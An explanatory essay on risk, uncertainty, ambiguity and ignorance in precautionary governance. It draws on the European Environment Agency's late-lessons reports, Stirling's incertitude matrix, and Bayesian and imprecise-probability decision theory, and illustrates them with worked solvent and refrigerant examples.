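# Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance in precautionary governance

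## What risk assessment asks, and what the late-lessons reports found missing

Precautionary governance is public policy on possible harms when science has not yet settled whether they are real or how large they are. It usually deals with chemicals, medicines, food, fisheries and new technologies, and it usually relies on risk assessment, which estimates how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Researchers who worked with the European Environment Agency, the European Union's environmental information body, came to think that risk assessment leaves out something important. Andy Stirling, who studies technology policy at the University of Sussex, and Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science at Lancaster University, did the most to work out why. They argued that officials use the word "uncertainty" for several different states of knowledge, and that the worst surprises come from the state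 in which nobody had thought of the harm.

### How a risk assessment works

The US National Research Council set out the standard four-step procedure in its 1983 report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, and regulators elsewhere adopted it with slightly different names for the steps. A hypothetical solvent leak into a city's drinking water shows how the steps fit together.

The first step is hazard identification, in which assessors use animal tests, workers' health records and the behaviour of similar chemicals to determine whether the solvent can cause harm, and what kind. Suppose that rats fed the solvent develop liver tumours, so the assessors list liver cancer as a possible harm. They then estimate how the response changes with dose. Suppose the studies suggest that each milligram a person swallows per kilogram of body weight per day, over a whole life, adds 1 in 100 to the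 chance of liver cancer. The third step is to estimate exposure, or how much solvent people take in. A 70 kg adult who drinks two litres a day, at 0.07 mg of solvent per litre, swallows 0.14 mg a day, or 0.002 mg per kilogram of body weight. In the last step, risk characterisation, the assessor multiplies this dose by the added risk per unit of dose: 0.002 × 0.01 gives an added lifetime chance of 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000.

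The last step uses the formula risk = probability × consequence. Each resident has a 0.00002 probability of developing cancer from the solvent, so the expected toll in a city of a million is 20 cancers. If the solvent threatens several kinds of harm, the assessor multiplies each probability by its consequence and adds the products. A water company can then compare the 20 cancers with the cost of a filter, or with the toll from another pollutant it could spend the same money on.

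That figure has weaknesses that more careful arithmetic cannot fix. The 1 in 100 comes from rats given high doses, and an assessor has to extend the dose-response curve down to the far lower doses that people drink. A different and equally defensible curve might give two cancers, or 200, or none. The assessor can at least report that range, but it is harder to report a harm that is missing from the list. If the solvent also damages the unborn children of people who drink it, and nobody thought to test for that, the sum leaves it out. The total is then the same as if the harm had been given a probability of zero, although nobody judged it to be zero.

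### What the precautionary principle permits

Policymakers had a partial answer to poor figures well before the European agency took up the subject. West Germany adopted the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, the "foresight" or precautionary principle, in the 1970s, and the UN General Assembly recognised the idea in its 1982 World Charter for Nature. The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This is much weaker than the principle's reputation suggests, because it rules out only one excuse for delay. A government may still decline to act because the measure costs too much or the damage would be minor.

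Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which David Gee quotes in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, requires environmental policy to rest on the precautionary principle but does not define it. Under the guidance in the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), an authority may invoke the principle when a preliminary scientific evaluation has identified potentially dangerous effects, with reasonable grounds for concern, and the science cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. The decision that follows is a political judgement about acceptable risk, and it can lead to a ban, a research project, a recommendation or no binding measure.

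The Commission set six conditions for any measure based on the precautionary principle. The measure should be proportional to the authority's chosen level of protection, non-discriminatory, and consistent with the authority's measures in comparable cases. Officials should examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting, review the measure as new data come in, and be able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. This last condition can shift the burden of proof. According to the EU's official summary, EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers must usually show that a product is dangerous (medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions), but under the principle an authority may, case by case, require the producer to prove that there is no danger.

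In practice, a lot depends on how strong the evidence must be before anyone acts. *Twelve late lessons*, a 2001 chapter by Stirling, Wynne and five fellow editors for the European Environment Agency, compares several standards. Criminal courts require proof beyond all reasonable doubt, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has worked with the balance of evidence, and the Commission asks for reasonable grounds for concern. Sweden's 1973 chemicals law required manufacturers to show safety beyond reasonable doubt but let regulators act on a scientific suspicion of risk. Laboratory researchers, by contrast, typically accept an effect only if chance alone would produce the result less than once in 20 times. This keeps false alarms rare but means that real effects are missed, especially in small studies. The editors complained that regulators had inherited this preference for avoiding false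 alarms without asking whether it suited them.

None of this addresses the term missing from the solvent sum, because the Commission's text applies only once someone has identified the dangerous effect. An official may act without an estimate of probability, but she has no ground under the text for acting against a harm that nobody can name.

### Two collections of late lessons

The agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) is a volume of 14 case histories running from 1896, the year of the first reports of radiation injuries, to 2000. They include asbestos, overfishing, the chemicals that thin the ozone layer and BSE, or "mad cow disease". Specialists in each hazard wrote the histories and other specialists reviewed them. A seven-person editorial team, chaired by the Danish environmental engineer Poul Harremoës, then drew the general lessons. The team had put four questions to every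 author:

1. When was the first credible scientific early warning?
2. When did regulators and other responsible bodies act, or fail to act, to reduce the risk, and what did they do?
3. What were the costs and benefits of those actions or inactions?
4. What lessons might help future decisions?

In many cases, decades passed between the warning and effective action, and in some, more than a century. Authors found the question about costs and benefits the hardest. Most were technical experts with no training in economics, but the European Environment Agency's editors thought the problem was more fundamental. They denied that the pros and cons of a decision can be credibly reduced to a single figure. If they are right, the formula has a problem even when every probability is sound, because the assessor has no common unit for adding up the consequences.

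People close to the events wrote much of this history. They knew the documents well, and some of them had taken a side in the disputes. Jim Bridges, who co-wrote the chapter on hormones in cattle, had advised the European Union at a World Trade Organization hearing on whether its ban on those hormones was legitimate, according to the biographies in the European Environment Agency's *Conclusions*. Two of the three people who wrote about tributyltin, a toxic paint for ships' hulls, worked at Greenpeace's research laboratories.

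The choice of cases is a larger worry. Nearly all of them are what the agency calls false negatives, where a warning existed and nobody took preventive action. A collection of disasters cannot show how often warnings turn out to be wrong. The agency conceded this gap, and the European Environment Agency's *Introduction* (2013) lists filling it as one of four reasons for a second volume. The others were to add hazards such as leaded petrol and DDT, to cover emerging technologies such as nanotechnology and mobile phones, and to consider how precaution might help with problems that span whole economies and ecosystems. Authors now structured their work around seven questions. Gee, who had originated the project, remained on the editorial team, but the European Environment Agency's *Acknowledgements* do not list Stirling or Wynne among the editors. The second volume reprinted the twelve lessons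 of 2001.

The two volumes contain 34 case studies, five of which describe precautionary action, by Gee's count for the European Environment Agency. For the second volume, researchers also reviewed 88 alleged false positives, cases where critics said regulators had acted against something harmless, and confirmed four, according to the European Environment Agency's *In conclusion*. This is evidence against the common charge that precaution mostly targets harmless things. It is weaker evidence about the true rate of false alarms, because the 88 include only cases that someone alleged, and a product that regulators stop early may never generate the evidence that would clear it. The 2001 editors had acknowledged that too much precaution leads to lost innovation and lost lines of research.

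### The lesson placed first

Of the twelve lessons, the editors put this one at the top: acknowledge and respond to ignorance, as well as to uncertainty and risk. They used the three words in strict senses. Under risk, assessors know the possible outcomes and can soundly assign probabilities to them; under uncertainty they know the outcomes but have no sound basis for the probabilities; under ignorance some of the relevant outcomes are missing from the list. (Risk in this sense is a state of knowledge, whereas the formula yields risk as a quantity. The state is what entitles an assessor to trust the quantity.)

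The editors agreed that risk assessment can save lives and give decisions a robust basis where its conditions hold. They also pointed out that somebody had assessed the risk, formally or informally, in every one of the 14 cases. But the assessors had neglected the "virtual certainty" that some factors would lie outside the scope of their assessment. This claim applies to assessments in general, including careful ones. A competent team can answer all four of the procedure's questions correctly for liver cancer and learn nothing about a harm it never considered.

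The editors argued that people can prepare for unknown outcomes rather better than in the past, while acknowledging the objection that nobody can prepare for what is by definition unknown. Their argument rests mostly on three of the other lessons, which are to fund long-term monitoring of health and the environment, to search for blind spots in the sciences on which regulators rely, and to favour diverse and adaptable technologies so that a bad surprise in one does less damage. They recommended humility about the available science and more care in decisions based on it, and insisted that this did not amount to blanket opposition to innovation.

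*Conclusions*, written for the European Environment Agency, narrowed the meaning of "precaution". Action against a known hazard, such as asbestos dust, is prevention. Action against an identified harm whose probability cannot be estimated, such as drug resistance spreading from antibiotics in animal feed, is "precautionary prevention". *Conclusions* reserved "precaution" for measures that anticipate surprises or limit their effects. By these definitions, nearly everything the Commission had authorised a year earlier in the name of the precautionary principle is precautionary prevention. The two official European texts thus used the same word for different things, and readers who miss this will think that the law already covers ignorance.

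### Where the distinction came from

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. He used "risk" for what can be measured, either by reasoning from symmetry, as with dice, or by counting past cases. He used "uncertainty" for what cannot be measured because the situation is too nearly unique to belong to any series. In one of his examples of risk, a champagne producer knows roughly what share of bottles will burst in the cellar and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works has no such record to consult. Knight argued that profit comes from uncertainty, since a hazard that a firm can insure against is only another expense. In the solvent example, a dose-response curve built on long records of exposed people would come close to Knight's risk, while a curve extrapolated from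 a handful of rats would count as uncertainty. Readers of Knight dispute whether his uncertainty also includes outcomes that nobody has listed. The usual reading is that it covers only cases where the possible outcomes are known, and the late-lessons editors defined their own strict "uncertainty" in that way.

In the same year John Maynard Keynes argued, in *A Treatise on Probability*, that probability is a relation between evidence and a conclusion, and that in many cases this relation has no numerical value. David Collingridge observed in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a society can easily change a technology while it is young but cannot yet foresee its harms, and that by the time the harms appear, change has become slow and expensive. In the early 1990s Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz argued that the people affected should join scientists in reviewing the evidence when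 facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent. In 1992 Wynne used the word "indeterminacy" for outcomes that stay open because they depend on how people will behave and on conditions the science took for granted. Stirling's 1999 study for the European Scientific Technology Observatory, an EU research network, separated how well people know the outcomes from how well they know the probabilities. This allowed him to add ambiguity, his term for disagreement about the outcomes themselves, to risk, uncertainty and ignorance.

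The European Environment Agency's editors acknowledged that Stirling's study supplied the initial framing for the twelve lessons, and they treated the 14 histories as an opportunity to test it. The categories came before the cases, and two of the people judging the fit had helped to devise them. The questions put to the authors also fit poorly with the first lesson, on ignorance. Asking for the date of the earliest credible warning assumes that there was one, and anyone who gave such a warning had already identified the harm.

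## Four states of knowledge, sorted by outcomes and probabilities

Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, arranges the four states in a two-by-two matrix based on the two things that a risk assessment multiplies, the probabilities and the possible outcomes. Knowledge of each can be "unproblematic" or "problematic". Knowledge of both is unproblematic under risk and problematic under ignorance. Under strict uncertainty only knowledge of the probabilities is problematic, and under ambiguity only knowledge of the outcomes is.

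Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up Scientific Incertitude*, a lecture in Tokyo, also listed the situations in which each state tends to arise:

| | Knowledge of outcomes unproblematic | Knowledge of outcomes problematic |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of probabilities unproblematic | Risk: engineered components, closed systems, frequent incidents, familiar contexts | Ambiguity: disputed pros and cons, contrasting impacts, diverse perspectives, alternative options |
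| Knowledge of probabilities problematic | Uncertainty: open and changing systems, rare events, human factors | Ignorance: novel agents, surprising conditions, new alternatives, "wilful blinkers" |

In *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, Stirling proposed "incertitude" as the name for all four states together, because experts so often use "uncertainty" for something they have already quantified.

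### One refrigerant, four cells

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a new refrigerant gas for use in five million home air conditioners. The gas burns about as easily as an older one that has been used in homes for decades, and fire services have good records showing that the older gas causes two house fires a year for every million units. This is a case of risk, because the assessor can state the outcome, its probability and the expected toll of ten fires a year. The methods Stirling lists for risk are aggregated probabilities, predictive models, decision trees, optimisation algorithms and Delphi surveys, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own.

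Delphi surveys look out of place among the risk methods, since people usually use them when records are missing. Stirling wrote in *Keep it complex* (2010) that the other methods differ mainly in discouraging a single "definitive" interpretation. He seems to have sorted methods partly by the kind of answer they give, and a Delphi survey often ends in one number, which probably explains its placement.

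The gas also leaks, and sunlight turns some of it into an acid that washes into lakes. Laboratory tests show that the acid harms water plants above 1 microgram per litre, so this outcome is on the list too. But nobody knows how well householders will maintain their units, or how much of the gas will become acid in real air. The assessor's sources give estimates of 2% to 20% a year for leakage and 10% to 100% for the share that becomes acid. The concentration in the lakes would be 0.05 micrograms per litre if both figures were at their lowest and 5 if both were at their highest. She faces strict uncertainty, because she can state this range, which straddles the harmful level, but has no sound basis for a probability that the true figure is above 1.

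Stirling's list of methods for this cell includes interval analysis and sensitivity testing, which means varying the assumptions to see which of them the answer depends on. Here, sensitivity testing shows that if leakage is 2%, the lakes stay at or below 0.5 micrograms even when all the leaked gas becomes acid. A maintenance rule that kept leakage that low would therefore protect the plants whichever figure for the acid is right. The assessor could also apply an uncertainty factor and set the permitted level at, say, a tenth of the harmful one. The list also includes legal questions about who has to supply the evidence and who has to be persuaded.

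Some decision rules need no probabilities at all. One that Stirling mentions in *Keep it complex* is to minimise regret. Suppose the maintenance rule costs €20 million and damage to the lakes would cost €100 million. A regulator who omits the rule and turns out to be wrong has lost €80 million more than necessary, while one who imposes it needlessly has lost €20 million. The smaller of these possible regrets comes with the maintenance rule, so the regulator imposes it. (Bayesians reply that anyone who makes this choice is acting as if the chance of damage were at least one in five.)

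The reservoirs are a case of ambiguity. Under every assumption in the range, some acid reaches the drinking water and stays there for centuries, at levels that toxicologists consider harmless to people. This outcome has a probability of 1, and the parties disagree only about whether it is a harm. The water company counts only illness, so it records no harm. A residents' group objects to any permanent synthetic residue in its water. A third party thinks the whole comparison is wrong because the assessor considered only the old gas as an alternative to the new one, and not ammonia or better-shaded houses. Stirling (2014) described such disputes as "contradictory certainties". *Risky Advice*, a 2011 column by Stirling and Alister Scott reprinted in The New Dawn, gives nuclear power, GM food and the Iraq War as examples, since all three were definitely happening and people still disagreed about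 whether they left the world better or worse.

For the reservoirs, the assessor can list the options, each party's criteria and the ranking that follows from each set of priorities, but she cannot produce one ranking that all the parties are bound to accept. The methods for this cell include public deliberation, scenario exercises, and backcasting, in which people describe a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. They also include Q-methods, in which participants sort statements by how far they agree with them and a researcher groups the people who think alike, and multicriteria mapping, which records how each participant scores and weights the options.

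Suppose that thirty years later biologists find that the acid stops a species of midge from hatching, and that the fish that fed on it have disappeared. On the day of the application, the assessor's table has no line for this effect, and she could not add one without knowing what happened later. She can still record that the acid lasts for centuries, that it will spread far from the air conditioners, and that five million households could not quickly switch to something else. These facts describe how badly placed society would be to deal with any surprise. Stirling's methods for ignorance are similar and include monitoring driven by curiosity, research that responds to public concerns, presumptions about evidence, and a preference for technologies that are flexible, reversible and diverse.

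### Three states, with dates

The European Environment Agency's late-lessons editors used a simpler scheme in 2001, defining risk, uncertainty and ignorance but not ambiguity. They placed disputes over values within the other states, writing that even under risk, subjective assumptions and values enter into the judgement of what is at risk. This has some merit, because people can disagree about what matters whether or not they know the probabilities. The editors also expected less of the methods for strict uncertainty. They considered safety factors, scenarios and sensitivity analysis useful but unable to adequately assess the impacts of different options.

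A table in the European Environment Agency's conclusions to the volume pairs each state with a type of action and gives dated examples. In the table, "present" means 2001.

| State | Example and dates | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Asbestos as a cause of respiratory disease, lung cancer and mesothelioma, 1965 to the present | Prevention: eliminate exposure to asbestos dust |
| Uncertainty | Antibiotics in animal feed as a cause of resistance in people, 1969 to the present | Precautionary prevention: reduce or eliminate people's exposure to antibiotics in feed |
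| Ignorance | CFCs and damage to the ozone layer before 1974; asbestos and mesothelioma before 1959 | Precaution: treat persistence and build-up in living things as warning signs, monitor widely, keep technologies diverse |

The dates show that a hazard can move from one state to another. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs, was a matter of ignorance until 1959 and of risk from 1965. The table has no entry for the six years in between, which presumably count as uncertainty. Under this scheme, the right response changes too. Nobody could have acted against mesothelioma specifically before 1959, though general caution about indestructible dusts might have helped. After 1965, the only sensible course was to stop people breathing asbestos fibres.

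A state of knowledge applies to a particular harm from a substance, not to the substance as a whole. The case histories record clear warnings about asbestos from 1898 onwards. For about sixty years, asbestos dust was therefore a suspected or known danger to workers' lungs while nobody suspected that it caused mesothelioma.

### The same words in other fields

Decision theorists use "ambiguity" differently, to mean that the probabilities are unknown. This usage goes back to the American economist Daniel Ellsberg, whose *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet on red from the second urn is ambiguous in Ellsberg's sense, although everyone knows the two possible outcomes and agrees on what each is worth. In Stirling's matrix, this bet falls under strict uncertainty.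 Some medical writers follow Ellsberg's usage. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, Han's account of clinical decisions uses "ambiguity" for doubt about what the probabilities are. Economists use "ambiguity aversion" to mean a preference for known odds, so the term does not describe the residents who object to acid in their reservoir.

Stirling thinks the choice of labels matters less than having a name for each state other than risk. This is reasonable for readers who have the definitions at hand, but members of a committee may interpret the same label differently. If told that officials should "reduce ambiguity", an economist may collect data while a sociologist may organize a public meeting.

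The best-known popular version of the distinction comes from Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, who spoke of known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns at a press briefing on Iraq in February 2002. Unknown unknowns correspond to ignorance, a connection Stirling also makes. Known unknowns fit strict uncertainty best, as with the level of acid in the lakes, which the assessor can ask about but cannot determine. Risk is harder to place, because the rate of house fires is a known known and the addresses of next year's fires are known unknowns. Ambiguity has no counterpart, because Rumsfeld was sorting facts by whether officials knew them, and people who know all the same facts can still disagree about what matters.

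Rumsfeld's three categories also leave out hunches. *Uncertainty in and around biophysical modelling* describes a wide spectrum between settled knowledge and unknown unknowns, which includes "suspected unknowns". A chemist who feels uneasy about the new acid but cannot name a harm it might do belongs on that spectrum but fits none of the three categories.

### How well the matrix classifies

The refrigerant was in all four cells at once, and most real products probably are too. Stirling accepts this, calling the cells ideal types that "typically occur together" and the matrix a heuristic and "not a taxonomy". This is a good answer to the complaint that real problems don't fit into single cells, but it is in tension with a proposal later in the same chapter. He recommends a screening step in which stakeholders apply detailed criteria and send ambiguous cases to participatory appraisal and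 others to ordinary risk assessment, where they judge that to be enough. The proposal works if stakeholders allocate parts of a case rather than the whole, and he does write of "cases and aspects". For example, they could send the fires to a conventional assessor and the reservoir dispute to a public panel.

Ignorance is much harder to screen for, because screeners cannot test for a harm that nobody has thought of. Every novel product involves some ignorance, so ignorance alone is no reason to treat one product more strictly than another. Screeners would have to rely on features that make surprises more likely or more harmful, such as novelty or persistence.

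The axis for outcomes combines two different problems. In the reservoir dispute, the list of outcomes was complete, but people disagreed about which entries counted. With the midge, an entry was missing. Agreement among the parties would not have revealed the midge, and discovering it would not tell the residents whether a harmless residue is acceptable. Combining the two problems can also put a case in a cell whose name doesn't fit it. Suppose the parties disagree about whether damage to water plants matters, and the probability of that damage is also unknown. Knowledge of both outcomes and probabilities is then problematic, so the case counts as ignorance on these axes, although nothing is missing from the list. It is better described as uncertainty and ambiguity together, which is another reason to read the cells as aspects of a problem.

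Knowledge of probabilities comes in degrees. The assessor who could bracket the probability for the acid within a factor of a hundred knew more than one with no bounds at all, yet both would tick "problematic". Some researchers have preferred a graded scale. *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies* compares the four types with a rival scheme by Walker and colleagues that has five levels of uncertainty.

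Where a problem belongs also depends on what the person classifying it knows. Stirling insists that uncertainty is a state of knowledge, not a condition of the world. The European Food Safety Authority takes a similar view in its guidance. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* separates questions too poorly defined for anyone to quantify from well-defined questions that a given assessor cannot quantify with the evidence then available. Two competent people can therefore place the same harm in different cells. The late-lessons editors allowed for this in the case of ignorance by distinguishing institutional ignorance, where the knowledge exists somewhere in society but does not reach those who decide, from societal ignorance, where nobody has it. The dates in their table refer to societal ignorance, since they record when science at large learned of a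 harm. An individual regulator may have learned of it much later.

Stirling uses nuclear power to show how badly experts can misclassify a problem. According to safety models, an average reactor would have a large release of radioactivity less than once in 1,000,000 years. After Chernobyl in 1986 and three meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011, he put the actual rate at more than once in 4,000 reactor-years, or about one serious release every ten years across some 400 reactors. The tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, so counting accidents instead of reactors would halve the rate, but the models would still be wrong by a factor of more than 100. This is strong evidence that the modellers treated the problem as one of risk without the knowledge to justify it. It fits less well with his further claim that the true uncertainties remain incalculable, because he calculated his own corrected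 rate from the accident record.

He attributes such mistakes to pressure from people who want a reassuring number. The matrix does not prevent either side in a dispute from choosing the category that suits it. Firms defending a product have a motive to call everything risk, and their opponents have a motive to call everything ignorance, which nobody can refute because an unlisted harm is always possible.

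### Whether research moves a problem towards risk

The dated table suggests that ignorance naturally becomes uncertainty when someone thinks of the harm, and that uncertainty becomes risk when someone measures it. Many officials assume that all problems follow this sequence. In *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding the PP* (PP stands for "precautionary principle"), Wynne (2019) complained that when institutions admit to scientific uncertainty, they take it to mean that a little more research will soon bring control.

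The table's own example of uncertainty, the danger from antibiotics in feed, entered that state in 1969 and was still there in 2001. This is weak evidence against the optimists because researchers hardly tried to resolve the uncertainty. The European Environment Agency's editors note that nobody followed up the early concerns about resistance until the 1990s.

Two other cases in the 2001 volume are better tests because, in both, research left people less sure. Canadian scientists built a mathematical model of how several fish species affect one another, and found that the interactions became more unpredictable as they added more biological data. Around the Great Lakes, where bird populations had crashed, intensive research kept raising new questions about the possible causes. The editors saw this as a serious challenge to the idea that more research is always a precautionary measure.

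They reported both cases briefly and without figures. On a milder reading of the fisheries result, the fish were as predictable as before, and the modelling only lowered the modellers' confidence, which had rested on leaving things out. For a fisheries manager who trusted the simpler model, the problem did move from apparent risk to acknowledged uncertainty, and he was better informed even if his job had become harder. The Great Lakes case is different because the list of possible explanations grew. *The social amplification of risk framework* cites a US National Research Council report for the similar point that scientific progress may reduce some uncertainties and uncover new ones.

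Stirling goes further with what he calls "inversity", the idea that increased knowledge can increase ignorance. He compares knowledge to a circle whose edge, where it meets the unknown, lengthens as the circle grows. The geometry supports him less than it seems to, because doubling the radius doubles the edge but quadruples the area, so each unit of knowledge has half as much edge as before. People can also now ask the questions along the edge, so these are matters of strict uncertainty and no longer of ignorance. The two cases show that research can add to strict uncertainty. It often does so by reducing ignorance, as when biologists first suspect that the acid harms midges but have no idea how likely this is.

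The editors still considered research useful. They wrote that if a thorough study shows a concern was unfounded, continuing to restrict the product is in no way precautionary. They wanted every hazard appraisal to specify what question further research must answer, how long the work is likely to take, who will pay for it, and whether measures against the hazard should begin before the results are in.

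## Can probability cover everything we do not know?

Stirling's matrix depends on the idea that people sometimes have no sound basis for a probability. Strict Bayesians think this never happens, because they use "probability" to mean how strongly someone believes something, and anyone can consult her own beliefs. On this view, strict uncertainty is just risk with little evidence, and a regulator who declines to give a number still has an opinion that others can infer from her decision.

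### Why it looks costly to refuse

The English philosopher Frank Ramsey, in a 1926 essay, and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, in the 1930s, proposed measuring beliefs by bets. Suppose a ticket pays €100 if acid from the new refrigerant rises above the level that harms water plants. If the assessor would either buy or sell this ticket at €30, her probability for the event is 0.3. Suppose she would also buy or sell, at €60, a ticket that pays €100 if the acid stays at or below that level. A bookmaker can then buy both tickets from her for €90. Exactly one will pay, so she will lose €10 either way. If her two prices added up to more than €100, he could sell her both tickets and she would also be certain to lose. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. De Finetti showed that a person's prices prevent this only if they follow the rules of probability, which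 here means adding up to €100.

*Review of risk and uncertainty concepts for climate change assessments* (Ha-Duong, 2012) describes interviews in which an expert divides 100 chips among the possible outcomes. If the interviewer instead asks about each outcome separately, the expert's answers may not add up to 100%.

A regulator who never bets with a bookmaker still has to make decisions, and inconsistent ones can cost her money in the same way. Suppose she spends €20 million to protect a northern lake district from €100 million of possible damage, which makes sense only if the chance of damage is at least 20%. She then refuses to spend €10 million to protect a southern district from the same damage, which makes sense only if the chance is at most 10%. But the danger depends on the same chemistry in both districts, so either both are in danger or neither is. Protecting only the southern district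 would have left her €10 million better off in either case.

The American statistician Leonard Savage built a theory on choices between options with uncertain outcomes in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). One of his axioms, the sure-thing principle, requires that if you would prefer option A to option B on learning that an event will happen, and also on learning that it won't, you should prefer A before you know which. He proved that anyone who obeys all his axioms acts as though she assigned a single probability to each event and chose the option with the highest expected value to her. Oehmen and Kwakkel (2022), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Ignorance in Engineering Systems Design*, credit the view that probabilities are degrees of belief with a large increase in the use of risk-based methods, because it let analysts use their judgement where they had no data.

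The betting argument has a weak point, which Keynes had noticed in 1921. In a passage quoted by Ha-Duong, he pointed out that an underwriter at Lloyd's needs only a premium that exceeds the probable risk, so his willingness to insure a ship doesn't show that he has an exact probability in mind. The bookmaker's trap works only on someone who will buy and sell at the same price. In Ha-Duong's example, someone buys a ticket with a €100 prize for €30 and later sells it for €50, and an observer can infer only that her probability of winning lies between 0.3 and 0.5. If she refuses to trade at prices in between, no bookmaker can trap her. So the Dutch book shows that beliefs should be consistent, but not that they have to be exact.

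### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg used two urns to test whether people choose as Savage's axioms require. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Someone offered €100 for drawing a red ball will usually prefer to draw from the known urn, and she will usually prefer it again if the €100 is for a black ball. By Savage's account, the first choice means that she gives red in the unknown urn a probability below 0.5, and the second means the same for black. But every ball is red or black, so the two probabilities have to add up to 1, and no single set of probabilities fits both choices.

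Savage's defenders say that someone who prefers the known urn has made an error, which she would want to correct once it was pointed out. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave a neat argument for this in 1961. She can toss a fair coin and bet on red in the unknown urn if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. Her chance of winning is then exactly one half, whatever the urn contains, so she has no reason to pay extra for the known urn. This is a good reply when the chooser can pick her colour. A regulator usually can't choose whether she gains from a chemical being harmful or from it being safe, so she has no opposite bet to randomise with.

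Ellsberg replied that many thoughtful people, including Savage himself, stuck to their choices after they understood the conflict with the axioms. Their persistence makes it hard to attribute the choices to confusion, but it doesn't settle the matter, since people can fall short of standards they believe in.

Preferring known odds can increase expected harm. Suppose a familiar solvent will cause ten cancers and the best guess for its unfamiliar replacement is eight. A regulator who keeps the familiar solvent because the number of cancers it causes is certain accepts two extra expected cancers. Ellsberg's defenders may think this reasonable, but they should have to say openly that they accept the additional harm.

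### Working with a range of probabilities

When the possible outcomes are known, Bayesians can often do more with thin evidence than the label "strict uncertainty" suggests. The assessor of the refrigerant knew that between 2% and 20% would leak each year and that between 10% and 100% of the leaked gas would become acid. If she treats the two figures as independent and spreads her belief evenly over both ranges, the chance that the acid passes the harmful level is 59%. A colleague who spreads belief evenly over ratios instead, so that leakage of 2–4% is as likely as leakage of 10–20%, would get 24% from the same ranges. The maintenance rule is worth its €20 million whenever the chance of the €100 million damage is above 20%, so both assessors would impose it, and neither needs a well-founded probability to decide. If the rule cost €40 million, they would disagree, and they could not settle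 the disagreement from the evidence they have.

The theory of imprecise probabilities, which the statistician Peter Walley set out in a 1991 book, lets the assessor keep the full range from 24% to 59%. Ha-Duong thinks this adequately answers Keynes because it keeps the link between beliefs and bets without requiring a single price for each bet. A range can still support a firm conclusion. Ha-Duong cites a 2005 climate assessment in which Elmar Kriegler used imprecise probabilities and found it very unlikely that twenty-first-century warming would stay below 2 °C without policy intervention.

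A range of probabilities doesn't always settle a decision, so the assessor needs a further rule. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed one in 1989, called maxmin expected utility. The assessor works out each option's expected value under every probability in the range, then chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Without the maintenance rule, her worst expected loss is €59 million, so she should impose the maintenance rule if it costs less than that. The theory can also explain Ellsberg's choices. If someone's probabilities for red and black in the unknown urn each run from 0.4 to 0.6, a €100 bet on either colour has a lowest expected value of €40. The same bet on the known urn has an expected value of €50, so she prefers the known urn.

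Strict Bayesians object that people who reason with ranges of probabilities can become less certain by learning something. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and draws one ball from Ellsberg's unknown urn. At first, the chance of heads is exactly one half. Then a truthful observer reports that the results "match", meaning either heads with a red ball or tails with a black one. The chance of heads now equals the chance of red, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who follows maxmin might pay not to hear the report. Defenders of ranges can answer that the report makes the chance of heads depend on something unknown, but it is awkward for a theory of rational belief to imply that people may want to avoid free information.

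The Bayesian objection is strong for outcomes that have already been identified. An official who says that no probability is possible can usually give at least a range, which is often enough to decide. Stirling's side fairly replies that a single figure hides how little supports it. Oehmen and Kwakkel, who link the renewed interest in Knightian uncertainty to climate change and the financial crises, raise related doubts about whose beliefs should count and how anyone can make sense of the frequency of surprises. These objections are good reasons to publish the range and the evidence behind it, but not to withhold numbers altogether.

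### Savage's small worlds and the "something else" hypothesis

All these methods start from a complete list of outcomes. Savage knew this and restricted his theory to what he called "small worlds", simplified problems that leave out most of what might happen, although his followers often omit the restriction. Without it, a person would have to consider every possible state of the world and then choose a plan for the rest of her life. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous", since nobody could even plan a picnic that way. He thought that choosing a suitable small world came down to judgement and experience. The solvent assessment at the start was a small world, and its probabilities could be consistent even though it left out the harm to unborn children.

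Bayesians usually account for missing hypotheses by adding one that stands for all of them. The philosopher Abner Shimony named it the catch-all hypothesis in 1970. It makes the probabilities add up to 1 even if the named hypotheses are all false, but it causes problems as soon as new evidence comes in.

Suppose that fish vanish from lakes near cities that use the refrigerant. Biologists have several explanations in mind, including disease and overfishing, and give them a combined probability of 0.9. They give the remaining 0.1 to the catch-all. The named explanations fit the evidence badly, and between them make such a sudden loss only 1% likely. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood, meaning the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. If L is the likelihood of the evidence under the catch-all,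 the new probability of the catch-all is

0.1 × L ÷ (0.1 × L + 0.9 × 0.01).

| Likelihood of the evidence under the catch-all (L) | New probability of the catch-all |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.92 |

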